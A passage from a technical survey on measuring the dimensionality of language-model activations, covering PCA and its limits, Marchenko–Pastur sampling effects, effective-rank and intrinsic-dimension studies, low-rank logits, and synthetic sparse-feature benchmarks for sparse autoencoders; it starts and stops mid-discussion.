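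Penalizing the squared weights of both matrices removes part of this freedom. In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved that the encoder then becomes the transpose of the decoder and G can only be a rotation or a reflection. Single hidden units can still mix several principal directions, but a singular value decomposition of the decoder recovers these directions. A penalty of weight α also shrinks the reconstruction, multiplying the coefficient along direction i by 1 − α/σᵢ², or by zero if σᵢ² is below α. With squared singular values of 600 and 300 and α = 30, the first two coefficients shrink by 5% and 10%.

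Making only the encoder nonlinear does not lower the minimum error, because the reconstructions still lie in the span of the decoder's k columns. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) credits this result to Bourlard and Kamp. A sparse autoencoder also has a linear decoder, but it usually has more columns than the activation has coordinates. The columns can span the whole space, so this lower bound on the error no longer applies.

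### One subspace for every input

The Eckart–Young theorem compares PCA only with methods that put all their reconstructions in one k-dimensional subspace. A method that uses k directions per input, but different ones for different inputs, can do far better.

Points on the coordinate axes are an extreme case. Suppose that each activation is +1 or −1 along one of the d axes and zero along the others, with all 2d possibilities equally common. The mean is zero and every direction has variance 1/d, so k principal directions explain k/d of the variance. With d = 4,096, 50 directions explain 1.2%. A dictionary that contains the axes reconstructs every activation exactly, using one active direction for each. This is consistent with the theorem because the matrix of exact reconstructions has rank 4,096, even though each row has a single nonzero entry. Each activation can be described in 13 bits,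 12 for the axis and one for the sign.

Some of the advantage of choosing directions for each input is automatic, though, and is not evidence of structure in the data. Even when the dictionary is just the principal directions, keeping the k largest coefficients of each activation instead of the first k never increases the error. For the activation with coefficients 0.5, 0.2, 2 and 0.1, keeping the two largest instead of the first two reduces the squared error from 4.01 to 0.05.

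Even on pure noise, a sparse method can explain much more variance than PCA with the same number of active coefficients. In high-dimensional Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, a tenth of the principal directions explains 10% of the variance, while keeping the largest tenth of each activation's coefficients explains about 44%. A sparse method that beats PCA in this comparison therefore hasn't necessarily found any features.

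### Principal directions need not be features

In the example of points on the axes, PCA also fails to find the axes. All the eigenvalues are equal, so any set of d perpendicular directions is a valid set of principal directions, and the set PCA returns depends on chance variation in the sample or arbitrary details of the software. Eckart and Young noted the same limit on their solution, which is unique unless the last singular value kept equals the first one discarded.

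Near-ties between eigenvalues cause almost as much trouble. Suppose two directions have variances 3.00 and 2.99 and no covariance. If sampling error adds a covariance of 0.01, the principal directions rotate by about 32 degrees. With variances 6 and 3, the same error rotates them by only 0.2 degrees. Interpretations of individual directions are therefore unreliable in a long tail of similar eigenvalues, even where the directions together span a stable subspace.

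Even when the eigenvalues are well separated, the principal directions may not match the features, because PCA makes its directions perpendicular whether or not the features are. Suppose two features vary independently, each with variance 1, along directions 60 degrees apart. The first principal direction is halfway between them, with variance 1.5, and the second is at right angles to the first, with variance 0.5. Neither matches a feature, however much data is used. PCA can also fail when the features are perpendicular. If two perpendicular features have equal variance and a correlation of just 0.01, the principal directions are at 45 degrees to both. PCA is sure to recover features individually only if they are perpendicular and uncorrelated and have different variances.

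Eckart and Young asked whether their components could be read as the independent factors behind people's test scores. They proposed giving the same tests to two groups of people and analysing each group separately. They thought this interpretation would be appropriate if the directions on the test side matched. For a network, the equivalent check is to fit PCA on two separate collections of text. Agreement rules out sampling accidents, but it is weaker evidence than Eckart and Young thought, because with the two features 60 degrees apart, both collections would give the same wrong directions.

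Some structure does not appear in the covariance. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) analyses data with one high-variance direction and one hidden direction. When the covariance does not reveal the hidden direction, a linear autoencoder's weights overlap with it no more than expected by chance, while nonlinear autoencoders can learn it. PCA also does not use the network's output, so it cannot show whether a principal direction matters for that output.

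### Fitting on a finite sample

So far, the eigenvalues have been those of the data being reconstructed. To describe a network's activations in general, we have to fit the subspace to a sample, and the error on that sample tends to underestimate the error on new data. The fitted subspace has the smallest possible error on the sample, so its error there is no larger than that of the subspace that is best for all activations. The sample error is therefore, on average, at most the true minimum. On new data, the fitted subspace's average error is at least that minimum, because no subspace can have a lower one.

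The gap between how well principal directions reconstruct the sample they were computed from and how well they reconstruct new data is widest for tiny samples. Fifty principal directions reconstruct any 51 activations exactly, since 51 centred points span at most 50 dimensions. If the activations had equal variance in all 4,096 directions, the same 50 directions would explain 1.2% of the variance in new data.

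The Marchenko–Pastur law describes what happens with larger samples. Suppose that the d coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that every true eigenvalue is 1. Let d and the sample size n grow together with a fixed ratio γ = d/n, no larger than 1. The sample eigenvalues do not settle at 1. They spread over the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², with density

f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ),

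where λ₋ and λ₊ are the ends of the interval.

Bandeira and colleagues illustrate the law with 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions. Here γ = 0.5, and the eigenvalues run from about 0.09 to 2.91, a 34-fold range. They point out that someone could mistake such a spectrum for evidence of low-dimensional structure. By the formula, the top 50 directions explain about 24% of the variance in the sample but only 10% in new data, which is what any 50 directions would explain. The participation ratio of the sample is about 333 instead of 500, as the sampling law of Chun and colleagues predicts.

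The interval is 0.96 to 1.04 for Wang and colleagues' samples of 10 million activations, and 0.13 to 2.69 for 10,000 activations of the same width. Tokens from the same text have related activations, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of tokens.

Sampling noise also tilts directions that do stand out. Suppose that one direction has a true variance λ above 1 and all the others have variance 1. According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if λ exceeds 1 + √γ. It then approaches λ(1 + γ/(λ − 1)), and the squared cosine of the angle between the fitted and the true direction approaches

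(1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1)).

With γ = 0.5 and λ = 2.5, the fitted direction is about 40 degrees from the true one. It appears to have a variance of 3.33, but its variance on new data is 1.88. The threshold is 1.71, so the first principal direction would give no usable information about a direction with 70% more variance than the others.

Real activations do not have a background of equal variances, so the upper end of the Marchenko–Pastur interval cannot simply be used as a cutoff between signal and noise. The 1/i spectrum, for example, has no flat part. Fitting the mean and the directions on one set of activations and measuring the error on another avoids underestimating the error, without assuming equal background variances. But this does not help to choose k, because each added direction extends the subspace, so the error on new data never rises with k, even when the added directions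 are pure noise.

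## How low-dimensional real network activations are

Researchers first measured the dimension of activations in image classifiers. Sanyal and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs, learn approximately low-rank representations. In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to several image classifiers and estimated intrinsic dimensions far below both the number of coordinates and the number of principal directions PCA needs to capture most of the variance. If the estimates were right, the activations lay near curved surfaces, which PCA cannot exploit. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, credits this study with discovering the "hunchback" profile, in which the estimate rises over the early layers and falls over later ones.

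Feng and colleagues argued in 2022 that rank cannot increase with depth. They defined rank as the number of independent directions in which a small change to the input can move a layer's activation. For small changes, each layer acts like a matrix, and a stack of layers acts like the product of those matrices. The rank of a product is never higher than the rank of any of its factors.

In a transformer, this reasoning applies to the activations at all positions together. The activation at a single position can gain dimensions because attention brings in information from other positions. For example, if every prompt ends in a colon, the last token's embedding is the same for every prompt (apart from any encoding of position), and activations at that position differ only after attention adds information about the preceding text. Schulte and Rügamer's proof that intrinsic dimension never rises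 between layers also applies only to all positions together, so a rise at the last token of a prompt can be real.

### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed measurements of linear dimension for language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has an effective rank of 2,351 in layer 7, 2,506 in layer 15 and 2,654 in layer 23, or 57–65% of the width of 4,096. The residual stream has an effective rank of 3,664, 3,611 and 3,634 at the same layers, just under 90% of the width, and MLP outputs are also near 90%. A spectrum whose i-th variance is proportional to 1/i has an effective rank of about 3,140, so by this measure the residual stream's spectrum is flatter than that one and the attention output's is steeper.

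Sampling error does not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues repeated the decomposition for layer 15 five times, using a different set of 10 million tokens each time. The effective rank of the attention output averaged 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and no singular value had a standard deviation above 0.5% of its mean.

The authors also tested how many principal directions the model needs in order to predict text. They replaced the activations at one site with their projections onto the first n principal directions and measured the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. They compared this with the loss after setting the activations at that site to zero:

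fraction recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with projections) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

For example, if zeroing a site raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.50, recovering 99% of the increase means bringing the loss back down to 2.005. This takes 39.1% of the directions (about 1,600) for the attention output, 95.3% (about 3,900) for the MLP output, and 96.9% (about 3,970) for the residual stream.

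These percentages are on somewhat different scales. Zeroing an attention output removes one contribution to the residual stream, while zeroing the stream itself removes everything the model has computed up to that layer. One per cent of the resulting gap is therefore a much larger error for the residual stream, so 99% recovery is an easier target there. The residual stream still needs more than twice as many directions, and applying the same absolute error tolerance to both would probably increase the difference.

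To show how far the pattern generalises, these are the effective ranks in the middle layers of other models, each also given as a percentage of the model's width in brackets.

| Model and text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, mixed English text | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| GPT-2, mixed English text | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
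| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English text | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English text | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed Chinese text | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

The attention output has a lower effective rank than the MLP output in every row, but its effective rank is not always lower than the residual stream's. The residual stream has the lowest effective rank of the three sites in Qwen3-4B, and also in Qwen3-8B when the text is code.

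In Qwen3-8B, the effective rank of the residual stream is more than a third lower on code than on mixed Chinese text, while that of the attention and MLP outputs barely changes. Wang and colleagues mention that the residual stream can have pronounced low-rank structure on narrow datasets. Narrow data can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-4B has the lowest percentage of all on mixed English text. A few directions with extremely large singular values could also lower the effective rank. If one direction has 1,000 times the singular value of each of the other 4,095, the effective rank is only about 1,310, although the other directions are all equally strong.

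The first version of the paper, *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (2025), counted the principal directions needed for 99% of the variance. The count was about 60% of the width for attention outputs and over 90% for the other two sites. The later version uses effective rank, which is also near 60% of the width for attention outputs. The two results are easy to confuse, but the measures need not agree, as the 1/i spectrum shows. The first version also called its count "intrinsic dimension", although it is a linear measure that doesn't use neighbour distances.

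### Where the low rank of attention outputs comes from

An attention block concatenates the outputs of its heads into a matrix Z, with one row per token, and multiplies Z by a learned output projection matrix W_O to get the attention output O = ZW_O. A direction of O could have little variance because the head outputs vary little along the directions that W_O maps to it, or because W_O shrinks that variation.

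Wang and colleagues separate the two causes. For a unit vector e in the output space, let v = W_O e. Then

variance of O along e = (variance of Z along v/‖v‖) × ‖v‖².

The first factor comes from the heads and the second from the projection. Suppose two output directions have variances of 4 and 0.04. If the heads' variance is 4 for both, then ‖v‖² must be 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the projection causes the whole difference. The heads cause the whole difference if ‖v‖² is 1 for both, because their variances must then be 4 and 0.04.

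Wang and colleagues computed both factors along every principal direction of the attention output. Among the leading directions, the output's variance closely follows the heads' contribution. In the tail, the variance drops mainly because ‖v‖² becomes small. They conclude that the low rank comes primarily from W_O, which stretches some directions much more than others. They found the low-rank structure in models with different position encodings, and with and without grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computations. They suggest this structure may be a basic property of attention.

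The split between heads and projection depends partly on how the network's weights happen to store the computation. Within one head, we can multiply the value matrix (which produces the head's output) by any invertible matrix M and multiply that head's rows of W_O by M⁻¹. The attention output stays the same, but Z and W_O change, which moves some of the variance from one to the other. Wang and colleagues' intuitive explanation, that the heads' subspaces overlap, does not depend on M, because M does not change the subspace that a head writes to.

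Why training produces such a projection remains an open question. Low rank in a network's weights is a separate subject with a longer history. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, trace it to the early days of deep learning and mention its use in LoRA, a method for fine-tuning large models. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains only an update BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, so the update has rank at most r. With r = 16, the update can change the matrix's output only within a 16-dimensional subspace, but the output itself can still vary in every direction because W still contributes to it.

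Low-dimensional activations limit the rank of weight updates in plain gradient descent. For a linear layer y = Wx, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is a sum of terms δxᵀ, one per token, where x is the input activation and δ is the gradient with respect to y. Every row of this sum is a linear combination of input activations, so if the inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace through the origin, each update has rank at most k. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each entry of the gradient separately, can produce updates of higher rank. A low-rank gradient does not imply low-dimensional activations, because a batch of 100 tokens gives a gradient of rank at most 100 however many dimensions the activations occupy over the whole training set.

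### Thirty directions on short prompts

Lee and Vijayan (2026) found in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* that 30 principal directions explain 40–90% of the variance of the residual stream in six open models with 6 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B. This result seems hard to reconcile with effective ranks in the thousands.

Lee and Vijayan's prompts test in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contains five pairs of words, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a sixth word whose partner the model has to supply. The markers "Q:" and "A:" introduce the words. Lee and Vijayan used 200 prompts for each of six tasks, collected the residual stream at every token, scaled each activation to length 1, centred the data and applied PCA.

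These activations are much less varied than those from general text. If each word is a single token, a prompt has about 46 tokens, and about 35 of them are the letters Q and A, colons and line breaks. The same few tokens therefore recur hundreds of times in nearly the same surroundings. If the activations of each kind of token form a tight cluster, a few directions can explain much of the variance, because the differences between five clusters fit into four directions. Lee and Vijayan find that queries, answers and the tokens between them form separate clusters along some of the 30 directions.

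Scaling the activations to length 1 probably does not cause the low dimension. Without scaling, a few very long activations could dominate the covariance, so that a small number of directions would explain most of the variance. But scaling discards all variation in length, so the result describes only the directions of the activations.

Lee and Vijayan then asked whether the model works out its answers within these directions. For each direction and layer, they predicted an answer word's coefficient from a linear combination of the coefficients of the query word and the separator before the answer. Averaged over the three best fits for each model and task, the variance explained in the answers' coefficients ranged from 65% to 99%, compared with at most 2% after they shuffled the answers. The fits were poor in the early layers and improved in the later ones. The shuffled baseline leaves some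 room for simpler explanations, because a direction that only tracked a token's position in the prompt would also give related values for a query and its own answer, and shuffling would destroy that relation too.

An intervention gives stronger evidence. It doubled the activation's components along the three directions with the best fits, at the last separator in five of the middle layers. In GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia-12B, this changed the model's answer in 96–100% of trials on three tasks, while an edit of the same size along the three directions with the worst fits changed it in 1–25%. The contrast was weaker in Gemma-3-27B, where editing the best-fit directions changed 70% and 72% of the answers on two tasks but only 9% on the third. All of these directions are among the leading 30, so the experiment shows that some high-variance directions matter much more than others for a given task.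 It does not compare the leading 30 with the thousands of other directions.

### Intrinsic dimension from layer to layer

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are even smaller. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 open models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Using TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator and Gride, they mostly found intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 37. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and recorded only the activation at the last token, from which the model predicts its answer.

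MLP outputs tend to follow the hunchback profile, while the estimates for the residual stream change more smoothly. The shape also depends on the task. The profile has a sharp peak on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and is flatter on science questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. The hump appears only where the model does clearly better than chance.

Joshi and colleagues compared these profiles with each layer's accuracy, which they measured by applying the model's final output step directly to that layer's activations. On MMLU, the steepest rise in accuracy always came after the peak in dimension. They interpret this as a phase of compression just before the model selects an answer, but they stress that the evidence is correlational. The last layer's dimension predicted performance poorly. It was weakly and negatively correlated with accuracy across Llama models, and the correlation disappeared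 in an analysis of all the models that did better than the baseline.

Joshi and colleagues saw the hump in the profile emerge during training in the Pythia models, which have 154 released checkpoints each. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally lowered the estimate in the last layer.

Results on ordinary text are similar. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, applied TwoNN to the residual stream of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their inputs were 50,000 Wikipedia extracts of 100 words each, split into five samples of 10,000, and they again used only the last token. Each model's residual stream has more than 3,500 coordinates, but the estimated intrinsic dimension was orders of magnitude lower. It peaked in the middle layers of all six models.

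In three models, a second peak appeared in the late layers. Osman and colleagues found such a peak when a token's neighbours switched from copies of the same word to other words, so the second peak may depend on how many different words the extracts end in.

Sentence structure also affects the estimate. Baroni and colleagues built pairs of sentences that used nearly the same words but differed in complexity. One sentence might join four clauses with "and", while the other nests them with "that". The nested version had a higher dimension in nearly all the models from around the middle-layer peak onwards, but with only two clauses there was little or no difference. Sentences with a clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") had a higher dimension than their rearranged counterparts in the early layers, but the difference vanished or reversed after the peak.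 Both sentences in each of these pairs end in the same word, so these comparisons avoid the problem of unequal vocabularies.

The models were tested with one layer removed at a time to see whether the layers near the peak do anything special. In four of the six models, the predicted next token for the nested sentences was especially likely to change when the missing layer was near the peak.

The absolute values are harder to compare across datasets. The estimates were highest for the 100-word extracts and next highest for the 18-word sentences with four clauses. Length may explain this, since longer inputs can vary in more ways. But the last word also affects the distances between neighbours, and it can be almost any word in the extracts but is always a verb from a short list in the four-clause sentences. One of the datasets of shorter sentences had only 2,176 sentences per sample instead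 of 10,000, and Baroni and colleagues suspect this lowered its estimates.

The profile is also unsettled. Mabrok tested six smaller models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and reports an intrinsic dimension of 1–3% of the width, or about 8 to 23 dimensions for a model with a width of 768. That range is in line with the other studies. But Mabrok describes the profile as an "hourglass", which suggests a narrow middle, whereas Baroni and colleagues found a peak there.

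All these values are probably too low, because nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate high dimensions. An estimate of 20 is therefore weak evidence that 20 numbers can describe the activations at that layer.

### Why the results do not conflict

The four main studies differ both in what they measure and in which tokens they sample.

| Study | Activations | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
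| Wang and colleagues | 10 million tokens of text at each site | Effective rank | Usually near 60% of the width for attention outputs; near 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Lee and Vijayan | All tokens of 200 short prompts per task; residual stream, scaled to length 1 | Variance explained by 30 directions | 40–90% |
| Joshi and colleagues | Last token of multiple-choice questions; MLP output and residual stream | Intrinsic dimension | Mostly 5–37 |
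| Baroni and colleagues | Last token of 10,000 extracts or sentences; residual stream | Intrinsic dimension | Orders of magnitude below the width |

The choice of measure alone can produce a gap this large. Suppose 30 of 4,096 directions share 60% of the variance equally, and the other 4,066 share the remaining 40% equally. Each strong direction then has about 14 times the singular value of each weak one. The 60% explained by the strong directions is well within Lee and Vijayan's range, but the effective rank is about 3,490, or 85% of the width, which is close to Wang and colleagues' value for the residual stream. Reaching 99% of the variance takes 3,995 directions.

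An estimator based on neighbour distances would probably give a value in the dozens for the same cloud. The cloud's participation ratio is about 83, and by Hadfield's argument, distances in a Gaussian cloud are roughly what they would be in that many dimensions of equal variance. TwoNN would tend to give an estimate below 83. A low estimate can therefore come from a Gaussian cloud as well as from a curved surface.

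The choice of tokens widens the gap further. If each kind of text varies within its own subspace, like the 300 prompts in the earlier example, a sample of one kind has a much lower dimension than a sample of many. Qwen3-8B's residual stream shows a smaller drop, from 3,140 dimensions on mixed Chinese text to 2,000 on code, perhaps because the code sample covers a narrower range of text.

Using only the last token narrows the sample even more. Prompts written to one template usually end in the same token, so their last-token activations differ only because of the preceding text. The sample therefore lacks the differences between tokens, which contribute heavily to activation variance in ordinary text.

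The low numbers do not imply that the model could run on a few dozen directions. A reconstruction that explains 60% of the variance discards the other 40%, and Llama-3.1-8B needs 96.9% of its residual stream directions to recover 99% of the loss. The most direct way to compare the studies would be to compute all their measures on the same activations, first with all tokens and then with only the last token of each prompt.

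### Low rank in the model's outputs

Golowich and colleagues found low-rank structure in a different object, a matrix of the model's output scores. These scores, called logits, are assigned to every token in the vocabulary and converted into probabilities for the next token. Most models compute the logits by multiplying the final activation by a fixed matrix, so a table of logits with one row per prompt has a rank no greater than the model's width, even when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

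This limit no longer applies when the table covers longer continuations. In the matrix that Golowich and colleagues study, each row is for a prompt h and each column is for a pair (f, z), where f is a possible continuation and z is a token. The entry is the logit of z after the model reads h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. The columns for each continuation form a block. Because the model processes h and f together nonlinearly, the architecture doesn't force these blocks to share the same few dimensions.

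With 10,000 prompts, 10,000 continuations and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full matrix would have 10¹³ entries, so the study kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. It then approximated the matrix at ranks from 5 to 500 and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the originals. In OLMo-7B, an open model, the error fell as the rank increased, following a power law, and the curve looked much the same for matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries. Other open models also had approximately low-rank matrices. In OLMo-1B, the structure was absent at the start of training and appeared early in pretraining.

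"Low rank" is a relative term here too. The singular values for OLMo-7B fall roughly in proportion to i^−0.536, so their squares fall only slightly faster than 1/i. If this held for all the singular values of a matrix with 10,000 rows, the best rank-500 approximation would capture about 76% of the sum of squared entries. That is far more than for a random matrix of the same size, but it would still miss about 24%.

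The low-rank structure is strong enough to be used for generating text. Golowich and colleagues approximated a target prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows of unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. They then chose each next token by combining the model's logits for the unrelated prompts with the same weights. This produced coherent continuations of the target prompt without running the model on that prompt during generation. For OLMo-1B, the resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of strong baselines such as earlier checkpoints from its training.

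If the logit matrix has rank r, each prompt can be described by r numbers, and a linear formula converts them into all the logits in that prompt's row. This describes the model's input–output behaviour, and the network need not store those r numbers at any layer. For example, if we added a thousand directions to the residual stream, filled them with random noise and made every later layer ignore them, the effective rank of the activations would rise but the logit matrix would stay the same.

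## Synthetic data with a known rank, and what each method should reconstruct

Nobody knows the true rank of a real network's activations or the true features behind them, so a reconstruction score can't be checked against a correct answer. Whoever generates synthetic data chooses the rank, the number of features and how many are active at once, and can therefore calculate how well PCA, clustering or a dictionary should reconstruct the data. The percentages below are calculated this way, except where a named study measured them.

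### Four ways to generate activations

A low-rank Gaussian with noise is the simplest choice:

x = μ + Bz + σε.

Each data point is x = Bz + σε, where B is a d-by-r matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1, and z and ε hold r and d independent normal variables with variance 1. The covariance of x has r eigenvalues of 1 + σ² and d − r eigenvalues of σ², so r sets the rank of the signal and σ sets the noise level. The data contain no individual features to find, because rotating the columns of B among themselves leaves the distribution of x unchanged.

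A spectrum-matched Gaussian copies the mean and covariance of real activations:

x = μ + VΛ^½g.

Here μ is the mean of the real activations, the columns of V are their principal directions, Λ is a diagonal matrix of the variances along those directions, and g is a vector of d independent standard normal variables. The copy has the same participation ratio and effective rank as the original, and PCA reconstructs both equally well with any number of directions. The copy loses any clusters, curved surfaces or sparse features in the original.

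A sparse sum follows the superposition hypothesis:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_N f_N.

The feature vectors fᵢ are N random unit vectors in d dimensions, with N larger than d. The coefficients aᵢ are sparse, with only about K of them nonzero for each activation. The data has rank d because the N random vectors span the whole space.

A confined sparse sum keeps the features but restricts the space:

x = B(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N).

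The vectors hᵢ are random unit vectors in r dimensions, and B is the same kind of matrix as in the low-rank Gaussian. The rank is now r, regardless of N and K.

Rank and sparsity are therefore separate settings, and neither low rank nor sparse features implies the other. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a set of activations can have rank 100 even if each activation has only two active features, and it can have rank 10 even if all 3,200 features are active in each.

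Published sparse sums differ mainly in their coefficients. Korznikov and colleagues use 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. All features are equally frequent in one version, while in the other their frequencies range from about one activation in 300,000 to one in 16, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, fix the number of active features and allow negative coefficients. Their main example has 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, divide 512 features in 256 dimensions into 12 groups, so that features from the same group tend to be active together. Grouping also changes the spectrum, because two features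 that always fire together act as one direction with a larger variance.

The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. It draws a Gaussian vector with one component per feature, and a feature can fire only if its component exceeds a threshold. The correlations between components, which determine which features tend to fire together, come from a matrix of rank 25, but the activations still span all 768 dimensions.

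Random directions are convenient but may be unrealistic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests a method for splitting an SAE's reconstruction error into components. The method worked as expected on synthetic activations built from a trained SAE's directions, but it failed on sparse sums of random directions (100,000 of them in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active), even without noise. The paper suggests that the random directions may lack some structure that the SAE's directions have.

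### What counts as an equal budget

Comparisons between methods usually give each method the same number of active coefficients, the same dictionary size, or the same number of bits to describe each activation.

Counting active coefficients favours large dictionaries, because it doesn't count the information needed to specify which entries are active. Counting dictionary entries, however, ignores how many of them each activation uses. For example, stefanhex gave K-means as many centroids as the SAEs had entries, about 4,000 or 16,000, but K-means described each activation with one centroid, while the SAEs used dozens of entries. PCA can't match a dictionary of that size, since it has at most d directions.

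Bits put a price on both the choice of entries and their coefficients. Suppose an SAE uses 32 of 16,384 entries. Since 16,384 is 2¹⁴, writing down each position separately takes 14 bits, or 448 bits in total. But the order of the 32 entries does not matter, which saves log₂(32!) ≈ 118 bits and leaves

log₂ (16,384 choose 32) ≈ 330 bits.

If each coefficient takes 8 bits, the coefficients add 256 bits, and the whole code takes about 586. A PCA code doesn't record positions, so the same 586 bits can hold 73 principal coefficients.

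| Description of one activation | Bits for positions | Bits for coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16,384 centroids | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 32 principal coefficients | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| 73 principal coefficients | 0 | 584 | 584 |
| 32 of 16,384 dictionary entries | 330 | 256 | 586 |

These totals leave out the cost of storing the centroids, directions or dictionary, which all activations share.

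A cleverer encoding of the positions would not save much. In *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences*, Chang (2009) studied signals whose entries are zero most of the time and Gaussian otherwise. When nonzero entries are rare and the allowed error is small, the lower bound on the number of bits is almost as high as the number needed to record the positions and then the values. The saving is larger if some entries are active much more often than others, because a code can give frequent entries shorter labels. For the 3,200 features of Korznikov and colleagues, the positions take about 175 bits when all features are equally frequent and about 140 bits with the long-tailed frequencies.

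The 8 bits per coefficient are a convention, and a comparison at equal bits is fair only if each method uses the precision that suits it best. For an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in all 512 directions, 73 principal coefficients take 584 bits at this precision and explain 73/512, or 14%, of the variance. Recording only the sign of all 512 coefficients takes 512 bits and explains 2/π, or 64%. If each coefficient has unit variance, this method reconstructs it as +0.80 or −0.80, where 0.80 is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable.

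### Twenty coefficients in 100 dimensions

The next table shows how well 20 active coefficients reconstruct each type of data, before any rounding. The middle column uses the principal directions as a dictionary and keeps the 20 largest coefficients of each activation instead of the first 20. The last column assumes we know the true features and which ones are active.

| Data in 100 dimensions | First 20 principal directions | 20 largest principal coefficients | True dictionary |
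|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian of rank 10, no noise | 100% | 100% | no features |
| Gaussian of rank 10, noise variance 0.01 per direction | 93% | 96% | no features |
| Isotropic Gaussian | 20% | 65% | no features |
| Sums of 20 out of 3,200 random directions | about 25% | about 65% | 100% |
| The same sums confined to 20 dimensions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the rank-10 Gaussian, PCA needs only half of its 20 coefficients. With the noise added, each of the ten signal directions has variance 1.01 and the total variance is 11, so the first ten coefficients explain 92% of it and the next ten add less than one percentage point.

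The sparse sum has almost the same covariance as an isotropic Gaussian, and PCA depends only on the covariance. The 20 leading directions explain 25% of the variance instead of 20% because 3,200 random directions don't cover 100 dimensions quite evenly. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the variances along the principal directions range from 0.68 to 1.38 times their average, and the top fifth averages about 1.25 times. Features that are much more frequent than the rest contribute more to the covariance, so with the long-tailed frequencies used by Korznikov and colleagues, PCA would explain roughly 30%. A low PCA score is not evidence against structure, since the true dictionary reconstructs these data exactly.

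Exact reconstruction is the best possible result, and a real method may fall short of it because it has to work out which 20 features are active. O'Neill and colleagues cite a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. K active features out of N can be recovered when the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times K log(N/K). For 20 active features out of 3,200, K ln(N/K) is about 101, so 100 dimensions may not be enough. The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is easier in this respect, because K ln(N/K) is about 210 and there are 768 dimensions.

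O'Neill and colleagues also prove that an SAE's encoder cannot find the correct code for every activation, even when recovery is possible in principle. The encoder computes its N scores with one linear map from d dimensions, so before the nonlinear step the scores lie in a d-dimensional subspace, which is too small to produce every correct code. Methods that search for the best code separately for each activation don't have this restriction, but they take more computation.

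Perfect reconstruction is uninformative for the sums confined to 20 dimensions. Any 20 linearly independent vectors span a 20-dimensional space, so 20 dictionary entries chosen at random also reconstruct every activation exactly, if their coefficients may be negative. A Gaussian of rank 20 would produce the same perfect scores, although it has no features. A test can distinguish the two structures only if it allows fewer coefficients than the rank. With five active features in the same 20 dimensions and five coefficients allowed, PCA explains less than 30% of the variance, while the true dictionary still reconstructs every activation exactly.

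The 65% in the middle column is also a baseline for SAEs. An SAE can reach it with 200 entries, two for each of 100 perpendicular axes, pointing in opposite directions. TopK then selects the 20 coefficients with the largest absolute values. Any set of perpendicular axes works about as well, so an SAE can reach this score without learning the features. Three of the four SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on equally frequent features explained about 67% of the variance and recovered almost none of the features.

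### The limit for clustering

K-means describes an activation by the index of its centroid, which takes log₂K bits for K centroids. By Shannon's rate–distortion theory, describing a Gaussian variable of variance 1 with mean squared error D takes at least ½ log₂(1/D) bits. *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) uses the same formula to analyze sparse codes.

An isotropic Gaussian of rank r has r such variables, so K centroids can reach an error of D per direction only if

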